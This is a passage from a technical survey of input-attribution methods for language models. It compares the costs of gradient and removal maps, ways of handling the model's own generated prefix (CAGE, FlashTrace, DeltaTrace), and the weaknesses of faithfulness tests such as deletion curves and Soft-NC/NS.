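String matching beats the trained networks on two of the three measures. Rezaee and colleagues treat implication as the gold standard because copied wording raises scores on the other measures. But the task was to turn listed facts into prose, so copied wording is probably good evidence of where a sentence came from. Their implication score also leaves out the case where a text neither implies nor contradicts the sentence, so a biography that omits a fact still gets a score on a scale from contradiction to implication.

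The networks also learn mainly from which prompts and answers occur together, which can differ from what the model used. Rezaee and colleagues describe the results as observational, not causal. The networks must be trained separately for each target model and, so far, for each type of task.

### What each approach costs

Computing a separate gradient map for each of an answer's M tokens takes M backward passes. Computing a single map for the whole answer, using the gradient of its total log-probability, takes only one. Integrated Gradients with K steps takes M × K passes for the separate maps and K for the single map.

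When you remove a prompt token and run the model over the saved answer, a single run returns the log-probabilities of all M generated tokens. Leave-one-out therefore fills every prompt column of the attribution table in N + 1 runs, regardless of the answer's length. ContextCite's number of runs doesn't depend on M either. Text-only methods, however, need the model to generate a new answer of about M tokens for every altered prompt.

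Here are the totals for a prompt of 1,000 tokens in 50 sentences and an answer of 500 tokens:

| Method | One map for the answer | A map for every generated token |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 1 backward pass | 500 backward passes |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 backward passes | 25,000 backward passes |
| Leave-one-out, by token | 1,001 runs | the same 1,001 runs |
| Leave-one-out, by sentence | 51 runs | the same 51 runs |
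| ContextCite | 32 to 256 runs | the same runs, with 500 fits |
| Leave-one-out by token, text only | 1,000 new answers (about 500,000 tokens) | not available |

A single map per answer is thus much cheaper for gradient methods, but hardly cheaper for methods that re-score a saved answer. (ReAGent is an exception, because it chooses its replacements separately for each target token.)

Even one map per answer takes a lot of computation in a large study. Admoni and colleagues needed six maps for each of their roughly 10,900 common-sense questions, one for the answer and one for each written explanation. At 500 altered prompts per map, LIME requires about 33 million runs for one model on that dataset. Integrated Gradients with 25 steps requires about 1.6 million backward passes, and separate maps for every token would multiply that number by the length of the text.

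### One score per answer or one per claim

A whole-answer map is far easier to read. In the example above, it has 50 sentence scores, compared with 25,000 scores in a table with a row for every generated token. But effects on different parts of the answer can cancel out. In the example by Miglani and colleagues, the scores of "Palm Coast" for golf, hiking and cooking add up to only −0.07. A combined map of the three hobbies would therefore make the town look almost irrelevant, even though it made golf much more likely.

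A whole-answer map can also make an invented claim look well supported. Suppose a model writes that a bridge opened in 1932 and cost £4 million, but its source mentions only the date. The map highlights the source, and a reader could easily take this as support for both claims. Separate maps for each claim would show that removing the source barely affects the probability of the cost figure.

One map per claim is usually better for checking facts, and with ContextCite it requires no extra runs of the model. Someone still has to divide the answer into claims, and splitting it into sentences wouldn't separate the date from the cost here. A single score for the whole answer is still useful for questions about all of it, such as whether a planted instruction controlled the response or which documents could be removed from the prompt.

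## The model's own words as causes of what it writes next

In the attribution table for the French translation, "Le chien est" receives 0.45 of the importance for "noir", slightly more than "black". The model wrote those three words itself in response to the prompt. You could leave the 0.45 on the French words, since they were part of the input when the model generated "noir". You could discard it and score only the prompt. Or you could pass it back to the prompt words that led the model to write "Le chien est". The choice matters more as answers get longer, because late in a long chain of reasoning most of the recent input is the model's own writing.

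### How much importance the prefix takes

Before chatbots were common, machine translation researchers were already measuring how much a model relies on its input versus its own earlier output. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021) used a version of layer-wise relevance propagation whose scores add up to 1 at every step, which let them compare the source sentence's share with that of the translation so far. The source's share tended to shrink as the translation grew, and models trained on more data relied more on the source.

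Nguyen made a similar measurement on a chat model, applying Integrated Gradients to short answers to 120 questions:

| Tokens | Share of importance |
|---|---|
| The answer so far | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt (standing instructions before the question) | 10% |
| Markers that format the conversation | 36% |

Much of the last share belongs to the start-of-text token, an attention sink that carries no content. Excluding the markers, the answer so far would have about 45% of the importance. The answers had at most 16 tokens, so a few generated words received more importance than the whole question. These percentages are rough because they are based on summing the sizes of scores that badly violated completeness on this model.

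Nguyen uses the measurement to warn against what he calls the self-attribution fallacy. A saliency map scores how much each earlier token mattered for one token, but it doesn't show what led the model to write the earlier words of its own output. Someone investigating an invented fact in a summary commits the fallacy if they see most of the importance on the summary's earlier words and conclude that the source document didn't matter, since the document may well have led the model to write those words. They may then change how the model generates text when they need to change a passage in the document.

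His remedy is to hold the prefix fixed and score only the prompt. In Integrated Gradients, this means setting the baseline for each generated token to its real embedding, so the token never moves along the path and its score is exactly zero. This also changes the order of the prompt tokens: the new ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the two top fives overlapped by 56% on average. Deleting the prefix columns from the finished table would not have changed that order. It changes because the method now measures every slope with the real answer in place, instead of a partly erased one.

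Holding the prefix fixed prevents the misreading but leaves part of the original question unanswered. In the Dutch example, the model wrote "leraar" (a male teacher) and then "zijn" ("his"). With "leraar" fixed, a map for "zijn" scores "her" and "teacher" only for what they add once "leraar" is there, so it leaves out the influence "teacher" had by leading to "leraar".

Pan and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse in models that reason at length before answering. In their pilot study, the reasoning received about 80% of the importance for the final answer, and over 90% as it got longer. The share of prompt tokens known to be relevant that ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% to under 10%. The trend is plausible, but the study used a single example, so the figures are only an illustration.

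### Keeping the text or writing it again

If a model told to "Translate to French" has already written "Le chien est", deleting the instruction probably won't make "noir" much less likely as the next word, because three French words are enough of a hint to continue in French. But if the model starts again without the instruction, it will probably never write a word of French. So the instruction has almost no direct effect on "noir", but it has a decisive effect through the French words the model wrote earlier.

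Scoring the whole answer captures some of the instruction's effect, because removing the instruction sharply lowers the probability of "Le" at the start, and with it the log-probability of the full sentence. But the score still measures only how likely the original wording is. A prompt change that made the model open with "Ce chien" instead of "Le chien" could lower the score as much as one that changed the colour of the dog.

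The network's internal vectors can change even when the generated text is held fixed. When "dog" is removed from the prompt, the network recomputes the vector at "chien", and the new vector can affect the probability of "noir". A removal test with fixed text therefore includes influence that passes through the prefix's positions, but excludes influence on which words the model writes there.

To measure that, you have to let the model write again. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this for chains of reasoning in *Thought Anchors*. To score a sentence, they had the model continue about 100 times from the point just before it. They then compared the final answers in runs that kept the sentence with those in runs where the model instead wrote something with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step often mattered more than those that carried out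 a calculation.

Resampling can also show that a sentence was dispensable. If the model skips a step and then writes it two sentences later, the final answer doesn't change, even if the next few words depended heavily on the original sentence. The drawback is that resampling takes a lot of compute. At 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of 100 sentences takes 10,000 continuations, most of them long.

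Neither measurement can replace the other. Nguyen therefore concludes that a test of a map that holds the text fixed should alter only the tokens that can receive importance and then re-score the original text, since generating a new answer would test a different claim.

### CAGE: passing importance back through the table

Row attribution, which adds the rows and keeps only the prompt columns, discards the importance on the prefix. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose to send it back to the prompt instead. Their method, CAGE, works on the table that any per-token method produces. Here is a small one with two prompt tokens, p1 and p2, and two generated tokens, g1 and g2:

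| Target | p1 | p2 | g1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| g2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Row attribution for g2 ranks p2 above p1, with scores of 0.3 and 0.1. But it gives the other 0.6 to g1, which came almost entirely from p1. CAGE divides that 0.6 between p1 and p2 in the proportions of g1's own row, adding 0.54 to p1 and 0.06 to p2. The totals are 0.64 for p1 and 0.36 for p2, so p1 now ranks first.

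For longer texts, CAGE sets any negative scores to zero and divides each row by its sum. Call the resulting table A, with empty rows added for the prompt tokens so that it is square. The total influence is

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

where I is the identity matrix. A contains direct influence, A² contains influence through one generated token, A³ through two, and so on. The series ends because no token can influence itself or an earlier one. To explain several tokens together, CAGE adds up their rows of Y and reads off the prompt columns.

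The same calculation on the French table gives these scores for "noir":

| Treatment of "Le chien est" | The | dog | is | black | French words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the importance there | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Drop it and rescale the rest | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.73 | |
| Pass it back | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.44 | |

"Black" still comes first, but its lead is much smaller. "Dog" rises to 0.28, mainly because it led to "chien". Whether that score is right depends on what "chien" contributed to "noir", which the table doesn't show. CAGE assumes that a token passes on influence in the same proportions in which it received it. But a sentence of reasoning might take a number from one part of the prompt and its phrasing from another, and the next step might use only the number. CAGE would still credit both parts. Walker and Ewetz fairly describe the method as an abstraction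 of how influence spreads, not a reading of the network's internal computation.

A more serious problem is that making every row add up to 1 puts all the importance on the prompt, even when the model wrote a word from memory. If a summary invents the cost of a bridge, CAGE will still divide all the importance for that figure among the sentences of the source. For someone checking facts, this is nearly the opposite error from the self-attribution fallacy.

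### What CAGE gains and what it discards

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with row attribution on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five base methods: sentence removal, ReAGent, context length probing, Integrated Gradients, and attention multiplied by Integrated Gradients. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 40%, comes from a test on school mathematics problems. They inserted "Unrelated sentence." between the real sentences and checked whether the maps covered all the real ones. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. With ReAGent on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, coverage was 0.20 with row attribution and 0.46 with CAGE.

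This is weak evidence because of how the test defines coverage. A real sentence counts as covered if its share of the total score is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share among the real sentences. In the paper's example, real and unrelated sentences alternate, so a map that gave every sentence the same score would get perfect coverage. The measure also penalises a map that correctly finds one sentence much more important than another. Passing importance back tends to spread it out, so CAGE might improve coverage without finding the right sentences more reliably.

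The deletion tests are better evidence. Walker and Ewetz replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. They summarised the results with two scores, RISE and MAS, both of which are lower for better maps. CAGE beat row attribution in all 120 comparisons, although the average gains were much smaller, at 11% on two datasets and 16% on the mathematics problems. CAGE improved sentence removal more than it improved Integrated Gradients. On MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, it lowered RISE for the larger Qwen model from 0.305 to 0.230 with sentence removal and from 0.395 to 0.361 with Integrated Gradients.

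CAGE replaces negative scores with 0, which is harder to defend. In the example by Miglani and colleagues, "Palm Coast" scored −0.88 for "hiking" because it made that word less likely, and CAGE would change this score to 0. A sentence in a prompt that warned a model against a mistake could disappear from the map in the same way. CAGE discards negative scores because scores are multiplied along a chain, so negative ones would make signs flip back and forth and large scores cancel out.

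Walker and Ewetz tested how much each step contributes, using sentence removal on 100 MoreHopQA questions:

| Version | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| Row attribution, negatives dropped | 0.241 | 0.360 |
| CAGE, raw scores | 0.214 | 0.332 |
| CAGE, negatives dropped | 0.212 | 0.325 |
| CAGE, negatives dropped and rows scaled | 0.186 | 0.250 |

They conclude that the method needs both steps. But dropping the negatives hardly changed the result, and most of the further gain came from scaling the rows. With attention multiplied by Integrated Gradients, even scaling made no improvement. The comparison doesn't include a version that scales the rows and keeps the negatives, so it doesn't establish that the negatives had to be dropped.

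### FlashTrace: one pass for a whole span

CAGE needs a row for every generated token, or for every sentence if it works at that level. At the token level, it would have to compute 5,000 rows for a chain of 5,000 reasoning tokens before it could pass importance back through the chain. FlashTrace (Pan et al., ICML 2026) avoids this by treating a span of tokens as one target.

The shortcut works because a token's value vector in an attention head is the same for every later position that attends to it. Suppose three answer tokens give "black" weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 in one head. The contributions of "black" to those tokens add up to 0.9 times its value vector, so FlashTrace can add the weights first and handle the long vector once. It then compares this total with the sum of the span's own vectors, using the proximity measure from Information Flow Routes. The heaviest computation no longer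 grows with the length of the span.

FlashTrace also has the same limits as that measure, such as the lack of negative scores. Because it adds vectors before scoring them, contributions to different parts of a long span can cancel if they point in opposite directions.

To get from the answer back to the prompt, the method works in hops:

1. Explain the final answer. Some of the importance lands on the prompt and the rest on the reasoning.
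2. Make the reasoning the new target, and weight each of its tokens by the importance it received in the previous step.
3. Explain that weighted span in a single pass, and add the new prompt scores to the old ones.
4. Repeat for as many hops as wanted.

Each hop counts only for the importance that was still on the reasoning when it began:

final scores = w₀ + ρ₀w₁ + ρ₀ρ₁w₂ + …

Here w₀ is the list of prompt scores from the first pass, w₁ and w₂ are the lists from the later hops, and ρ is the share that a pass leaves on the reasoning. Suppose the scores for the answer give 0.2 of the importance to the prompt and 0.8 to the reasoning, and the scores for the reasoning give 0.3 to the prompt and 0.7 to earlier reasoning. After one hop, the prompt has 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44. The other 0.56 stays on the earlier reasoning unless you add more hops.

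Pan and colleagues use one hop for their main results. With an input of 100 tokens and a target of 5,000, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds and Information Flow Routes took over 38 minutes. The paper bases its claim of a 130-fold speedup on this comparison. The gain is much smaller when the answer is short. On questions with 2,048 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 3.6 seconds, Information Flow Routes 5.1 and AttnLRP 1.2.

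FlashTrace's shortcut loses a little accuracy but is much faster, which seems a good trade for most uses. It took 0.72 seconds per MoreHopQA question and scored 0.128 on RISE, where lower is better. A version that traces every reasoning token separately took 11.2 seconds and scored 0.116.

The evidence for the hops themselves is poor. Pan and colleagues write that recursion significantly improves the maps, but their own figures for MoreHopQA show almost no effect:

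| Hops | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.209 |

Information Flow Routes scored 0.146 and 0.228 on the same task. Most of FlashTrace's lead must therefore come from something other than passing importance back, probably the way it combines the answer's tokens. When the model wrote code, FlashTrace scored 0.013 on RISE and Information Flow Routes scored 0.707. This gap is hard to believe without further explanation, because both methods rely on the same proximity measure.

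Pan and colleagues also checked how many known relevant tokens each method put in its top 10%. One of these tasks hides a chain of assignments, such as one variable copied from another, in filler text. FlashTrace found 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens, and no rival found more than 25%. A later comparison by Liang and colleagues largely removes this lead. They ranked only the tokens in the passage, not the rest of the prompt. For the shortest chains, with the same 10% limit, Information Flow Routes rose from 14% to 81% and AttnLRP from 21% to 83%, while FlashTrace stayed at about 70%. The older methods had apparently ranked the relevant tokens well within the passage, but tokens from elsewhere in the prompt had taken up places in their top 10%.

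### DeltaTrace: shares of a measured change

DeltaTrace (Liang et al., October 2026) explains the log-probability of the whole response, including the reasoning, so it doesn't need to pass importance back through the reasoning to the prompt. If a prompt word mattered to a reasoning step, masking the word lowers the probability of that step, and this drop counts directly toward the word's score.

The method compares two runs of the model on the same fixed response. One uses the original prompt. In the other, an end-of-sequence token replaces every prompt token that the map should score. The quantity to divide up is

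ΔF = log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | masked prompt)

DeltaTrace then works backwards through the network, much as a gradient does, but it uses the slope of the straight line between the two runs, known as a secant, instead of the slope at the real input. In the saturation example, the gradient at x = 2 is zero, but the secant from 0 to 2 has a slope of 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the full change of 1.

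Attention needs an extra rule because the weights and the value vectors both change between the runs. If a weight rises from 0.2 in the masked run to 0.6 in the original, and a number in the value vector rises from 1 to 2, their product rises from 0.2 to 1.2. DeltaTrace multiplies each change by the average of the other quantity, so the weight gets 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and the value gets 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, which add up to the full rise of 1.0. This division is also the Shapley split for two factors. Unlike Information Flow Routes, DeltaTrace can credit a word for directing attention to another word.

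Each token ends up with a positive or negative score, and the scores add up to ΔF, apart from rounding, so you can add the scores of several tokens to get one for a sentence or a passage. But each score is a share of a joint change, so masking only a token with a score of 2 wouldn't necessarily lower the log-probability by 2. In the Tokyo example, masking "Japan" alone would have no effect, but a method of this kind would probably give it part of the drop from masking both clues. The shares also depend on rules for individual operations, so DeltaTrace, like AttnLRP, lacks implementation invariance.

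The method takes two forward runs and one backward pass. On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, it took 11.4 seconds per map, and FlashTrace with one hop took 12.2 seconds.

Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 1,243 examples from the tasks Pan and colleagues had released. The table shows RISE scores, where lower is better. In the retrieval tasks, the model has to find numbers hidden in filler text. "Removal" masks one sentence at a time, CLP is context length probing, and IFR is Information Flow Routes.

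| Task | Removal | ReAGent | CLP | IFR | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find 2 keys | 0.095 | 0.117 | 0.098 | 0.075 | 0.196 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
| Find 4 keys | 0.239 | 0.260 | 0.253 | 0.115 | 0.263 | 0.113 | 0.145 |
| Find 8 keys | 0.499 | 0.487 | 0.510 | 0.371 | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 |
| Find 2 values of one key | 0.134 | 0.188 | 0.156 | 0.069 | 0.140 | 0.069 | 0.060 |
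| Find 4 values | 0.186 | 0.211 | 0.217 | 0.073 | 0.193 | 0.070 | 0.059 |
| Find 8 values | 0.351 | 0.369 | 0.393 | 0.205 | 0.285 | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Trace a variable, 2 steps | 0.384 | 0.438 | 0.374 | 0.161 | 0.319 | 0.132 | 0.100 |
| Trace a variable, 4 steps | 0.354 | 0.397 | 0.328 | 0.102 | 0.324 | 0.110 | 0.101 |
| Trace a variable, 6 steps | 0.458 | 0.486 | 0.423 | 0.125 | 0.338 | 0.122 | 0.111 |
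| Trace a variable, 10 steps | 0.466 | 0.495 | 0.451 | 0.153 | 0.357 | 0.143 | 0.140 |
| HotpotQA | 0.133 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.075 | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| MATH | 0.380 | 0.388 | 0.362 | 0.354 | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| MoreHopQA | 0.249 | 0.265 | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |

DeltaTrace has the lowest, and therefore best, score on ten of the thirteen tasks. FlashTrace is best on the other three, which all have several keys, and DeltaTrace ranks fourth on the one with eight keys. On MAS, DeltaTrace is best on every task except those with four and eight keys. Some of its leads are very small, such as 0.1403 against 0.1427 for the longest variable chains, but its leads on MATH and MoreHopQA are large.

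DeltaTrace's losses are odd, because on the same three tasks it found more of the relevant tokens than any other method. With eight keys, it ranked 14% of the relevant tokens in its top 10%, compared with 8% for FlashTrace. Either the response also depended heavily on tokens that the task's designers hadn't marked as relevant, or DeltaTrace ranked the remaining tokens badly. On HotpotQA, AttnLRP found all the supporting sentences slightly more often than DeltaTrace (87.5% to 85.4%), a difference of one question out of 48.

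### Whether the test favours DeltaTrace

DeltaTrace divides up the change caused by replacing prompt tokens with end-of-sequence tokens, and the test makes the same replacement. When the test has masked everything, it reaches exactly the state that DeltaTrace used as its reference. DeltaTrace's scores would therefore include any side effects of the end-of-sequence token along with the loss of the word. A method that measured only the loss of the word would then do worse on this test, even if its scores were accurate.

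This advantage can't be the whole explanation. The removal method in the comparison derives from code by Walker and Ewetz that uses the same token, and it did far worse. But it masks whole sentences and gives every token in a sentence the same score, which puts it at a disadvantage in a test that masks individual tokens.

The choice of target probably matters more. The test re-scores the whole response, which is also what DeltaTrace explains. But the figures for the five older methods almost exactly match those of Pan and colleagues, who had the methods explain only the final answer. That is a large mismatch on MATH, where most of the response is reasoning. Having the older methods explain every token of the response, and repeating the test with a different mask, would show how much of DeltaTrace's lead is real.

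A second model gave similar results. On Qwen3.5-9B, where many layers keep a running memory instead of attending to every earlier token, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on nine of thirteen tasks on RISE and twelve on MAS. On RISE, it again lost all three tasks with several keys. The comparison on this model included no other method.

### Images and agents

Models that answer questions about images split each image into a grid of patches, which become input tokens alongside the text. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing the Evidence* that existing methods rank few patches near the top, partly because evidence from an image reaches the answer through many words of the reasoning. In one example, a patch showing an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 when they scored only its direct influence, 51st when they followed the strongest route through the reasoning, and 2nd when they added up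 all the routes.

VTRACE adds up the routes with the formula (I − γW)⁻¹ − I, where W holds the direct scores and γ reduces the weight of longer routes. With γ = 1, this is algebraically the same as CAGE's formula, though VTRACE divides the table of scores by its largest entry instead of scaling each row. It then masks the image, the text, and both together, and uses the resulting drops in the response's log-probability to adjust the balance between image and text. On MMStar, a set of questions about images, deletion in order of VTRACE's scores gave a RISE of 0.180, compared with 0.204 for FlashTrace. Like CAGE and FlashTrace, VTRACE keeps only positive contributions.

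The choice between fixed and regenerated text is harder for agents that use tools over many turns. The input to a late step includes search results or error messages that the model didn't write but received only because of commands it wrote earlier. Holding the record fixed treats those results as given. But changing the user's request might lead the agent to run a different search, which would give later steps different text to work from. Re-scoring the original record can't show what the agent would do with that text, so finding out requires running the agent and its tools again.

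## How to test a map when the right answer is unknown

Nobody can look up which words a model relied on, so a saliency map can't be checked against a known answer. Asking people which words matter shows only whether the map looks plausible to them. Most researchers instead alter the text and check whether the model's output changes as the map implies. Others plant a fact in the prompt, so they know in advance which words should score highest. Researchers disagree about how much either test proves.

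### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes tokens from the highest score down and records the target's probability after each removal. If the ranking is good, the probability should fall early. Suppose one map ranks the English words for "noir" as black, dog, is, The, and another ranks them as dog, is, black, The. "Le chien est" stays in place, and the probabilities are invented:

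| Words removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Second map | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.56 |

The area is the sum of the five probabilities, with the first and last counted at half weight, divided by the four steps. The first map has the smaller area because it removes "black" first.

This area is essentially the RISE score in the tests of CAGE, FlashTrace and DeltaTrace. RISE is named after a 2018 method by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko for explaining image classifiers. It depends only on how the tokens are ranked. Magnitude aligned scoring (MAS) adds a penalty when the sizes of the scores don't match the sizes of the drops. In the French attribution table, "black" has 73% of the prompt's importance for "noir", but removing it here causes 87% of the total fall, so MAS would penalise the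 difference.

An insertion test starts from an emptied text and restores tokens from the highest score down, so a good map makes the probability rise early. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply the same two ideas to a single set of top-scoring tokens:

comprehensiveness = p(target | full text) − p(target | text without the top tokens)

sufficiency = p(target | full text) − p(target | top tokens only)

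A good set of tokens scores high on comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low on sufficiency, because removing the rest of the text lowers the probability only slightly.

The two measures can disagree about the same token. In the Tokyo example, where either "Japan" or "yen" is enough, the set containing only "Japan" scores 0 on both measures, which is perfect for sufficiency and the worst result for comprehensiveness. If the model needs both clues, the set scores 0.8 on both, which is good for comprehensiveness and bad for sufficiency. A poor result on one measure therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the word.

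### From one probability to the whole distribution

These tests come from classification. When Zhao and Shan treated each generated token as a label, altering the text often reduced the token's probability almost to zero. The drop was then about equal to the original probability no matter which tokens they had removed, so the test couldn't separate good maps from bad ones. Rescaling the drops might have helped, but each input could need a different scale.

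They therefore compare the model's predictions for the whole vocabulary, using the Hellinger distance:

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √( Σ_v (√p_v − √q_v)² )

Here p_v and q_v are the probabilities of token v before and after the change. The distance is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no tokens in common. If the probabilities of "noir", "brun" and "blanc" change from 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 to 0.24, 0.40 and 0.36, the distance is about 0.46.

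A softer test zeroes out part of each token's embedding instead of removing whole tokens. The attribution scores must lie between 0 and 1, and each score sets the chance that any given number in the token's embedding is kept or zeroed. A token with a score of 0.7 keeps about 70% of these numbers when the test keeps important tokens, and loses about 70% when the test removes them. Low-scoring tokens therefore affect the result too, whereas a test of the top five tokens ignores them.

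Write P for the original prediction, P_kept and P_removed for the predictions after the two kinds of change, and P_empty for the prediction when every embedding is zero. The two measures are

Soft-NC = H(P, P_removed) / H(P, P_empty)

Soft-NS = max(0, H(P, P_empty) − H(P, P_kept)) / H(P, P_empty)

The letters stand for normalised comprehensiveness and normalised sufficiency, and higher is better for both. If emptying the text moves the prediction by 0.8, removing the important parts moves it by 0.6, and keeping only those parts moves it by 0.2, both measures equal 0.75. For stories and biographies, Zhao and Shan apply both measures at every fifth generated token and average the results.

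Using the whole distribution solves the sensitivity problem, but the test then also counts effects on tokens other than the one the map explains. For example, a prompt word that shifts probability from "brun" to "blanc" without affecting "noir" raises the Hellinger distance. A map for "noir" could correctly give that word a low score and be rated worse for it.

### When one map keeps more text than another

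*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, by Huang and Chan, identifies another flaw in Soft-NC and Soft-NS. Maps with higher average scores keep more of the text in one test and remove more in the other. A map that gives every token 0.9 contains no information about which tokens matter, yet it keeps 90% of the text in the test that rewards keeping text and removes 90% in the test that rewards removing it.

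Their measurements on film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model show how large the differences are:

| Method | Words kept, on average | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Value Zeroing blocks each token's contribution inside the network in turn and measures the effect. On Soft-NS, random scores beat every real method except Grad-ELLM, which is strong evidence of the bias. The evidence of bias in Soft-NC is weaker, because random scores removed over four times as many words as Integrated Gradients and did no better.

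This objection matters because much of the evidence for ReAGent, Noiser and HETA consists of Soft-NC and Soft-NS results. How much it affects those results depends on how each study scaled its scores.

To correct the bias, Huang and Chan raise every score in a map to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π:

(1/m) × Σ_i s_i^α = π

where m is the number of tokens. Scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, for example, keep 1.1 tokens on average. With α = ½ they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6. The order doesn't change, but every map now keeps the same expected amount of text. The corrected measures, π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS, repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, average 15 random draws at each value, and report the area under the resulting curve.

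### Grad-ELLM under its own test

Huang and Chan also propose an attribution method, Grad-ELLM. At a given layer, it scores token i as

max(0, w_i × (g · v_i))

Here v_i is the token's value vector and g is the gradient of the target's logit with respect to the attention block's output. The product g · v_i estimates how much the token's content raises the logit. The weight w_i measures how well the token's key matches the current query, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method uses w_i instead of the softmax attention weight, which tends to concentrate on a few tokens. It then combines the scores from several layers. A map takes about 0.3 seconds, compared with 45 seconds for Value Zeroing.

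The averages below cover two sets of film reviews, yes/no questions about a passage, story questions and biographies:

| Method | π-Soft-NC, Llama | π-Soft-NC, Mistral | π-Soft-NS, Llama | π-Soft-NS, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.520 | 0.487 | 0.454 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.887 | 0.517 | 0.505 | 0.460 |
| Input times gradient | 0.878 | 0.493 | 0.504 | 0.467 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.864 | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.458 |
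| Last-layer attention | 0.768 | 0.507 | 0.493 | 0.461 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.766 | 0.516 | 0.495 | 0.463 |
| ReAGent | 0.761 | 0.502 | 0.459 | 0.419 |
| Random scores | 0.779 | 0.499 | 0.427 | 0.365 |

(DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the layers.) Grad-ELLM has the best π-Soft-NC on both models, and no method is clearly best on π-Soft-NS. But its lead on Llama comes entirely from the yes/no questions, where it scores 2.40. A value above 1 means removing the important words moved the prediction further than emptying the whole text, so such a score is hard to interpret as a measure of importance. On the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, while Value Zeroing and attention average 0.57.

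On Mistral, its lead over DeepLIFT is 0.003. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan also search for the number of layers to combine that does best on these same measures. They don't tune the other methods comparably, so such a small lead is weak evidence that the method is better.

The results for random scores are more informative. On single-sentence film reviews with Mistral, random scores have a higher π-Soft-NC than any real method. On the same reviews with Llama, most methods beat random scores on π-Soft-NS only when at least half of the text stays in place. Huang and Chan suggest that the model may need the surrounding words to do the task, or that the maps may rank their top tokens in the wrong order, but these explanations can't be separated with their test.

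A second version of the test holds the attention weights at their original values while removing content, so the model can't shift its attention to other words. In this version, Value Zeroing replaces Grad-ELLM as the top method in π-Soft-NC on Llama. The first version measures whether the model can compensate for the loss of a word, while the second is closer to measuring what the word contributed in the original run.

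### Judging removal by removal

The first step of a deletion test measures the same thing as a leave-one-out score. If both use the same replacement for the missing token, no other method can do better than leave-one-out at that step. A gradient map might measure sensitivity perfectly and still do worse, because the test defines importance as the effect of removing a token.

The later steps of a deletion test are less circular. In the Tokyo example, leave-one-out gives both clues a score of 0, so they could fall anywhere in the ranking. Shapley values put both near the top, and the probability falls once both are deleted. A deletion test can therefore expose a removal method that misses redundant clues, but it can't show that removal is the right definition of importance.

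Testing a map with a different kind of replacement from the one used to make it also helps. ReAGent replaces tokens with plausible words, and Zhao and Shan test it by zeroing parts of the embeddings, so its good results don't simply repeat its own measurements. DeltaTrace uses the same replacement token to make the map and to test it.

Huang and Chan also ran ordinary deletion tests on the three classification datasets. They recorded how often the answer changed instead of how far its probability fell, so higher is better here:

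| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.286 | 0.283 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.276 | 0.302 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.269 | 0.271 |
| ReAGent | 0.237 | 0.233 |
| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.238 |

Value Zeroing does well, as expected of a method that works by removal. ReAGent does about as well as chance, although it beat the other methods in nearly every comparison in its original tests. This may be partly because Huang and Chan saved time by limiting it to 32 rounds and two runs, far fewer rounds than it averaged in the original experiments. A method's rank depends on the test and the settings.

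### Fluent edits

All these tests damage the text, so they share a weakness with removal maps. The model's answer may change only because it handles damaged text badly.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unnatural the altered texts look to a model. They took 200 film-review sentences and set a threshold at the 99th percentile of how improbable the model found them. They then altered between 10% and 50% of the tokens and counted how many of the resulting texts crossed the threshold. The model was an instruction-tuned version of Gemma, with two billion parameters. With the tokens chosen by gradient norm, the results were:

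| Change to the top-scoring tokens | Texts past the threshold |
|---|---|
| Replace with an "unknown" token | 97.5% |
| Replace with a mask token | 94.8% |
| Block all attention to them | 80.9% |
| Delete | 19.9% |
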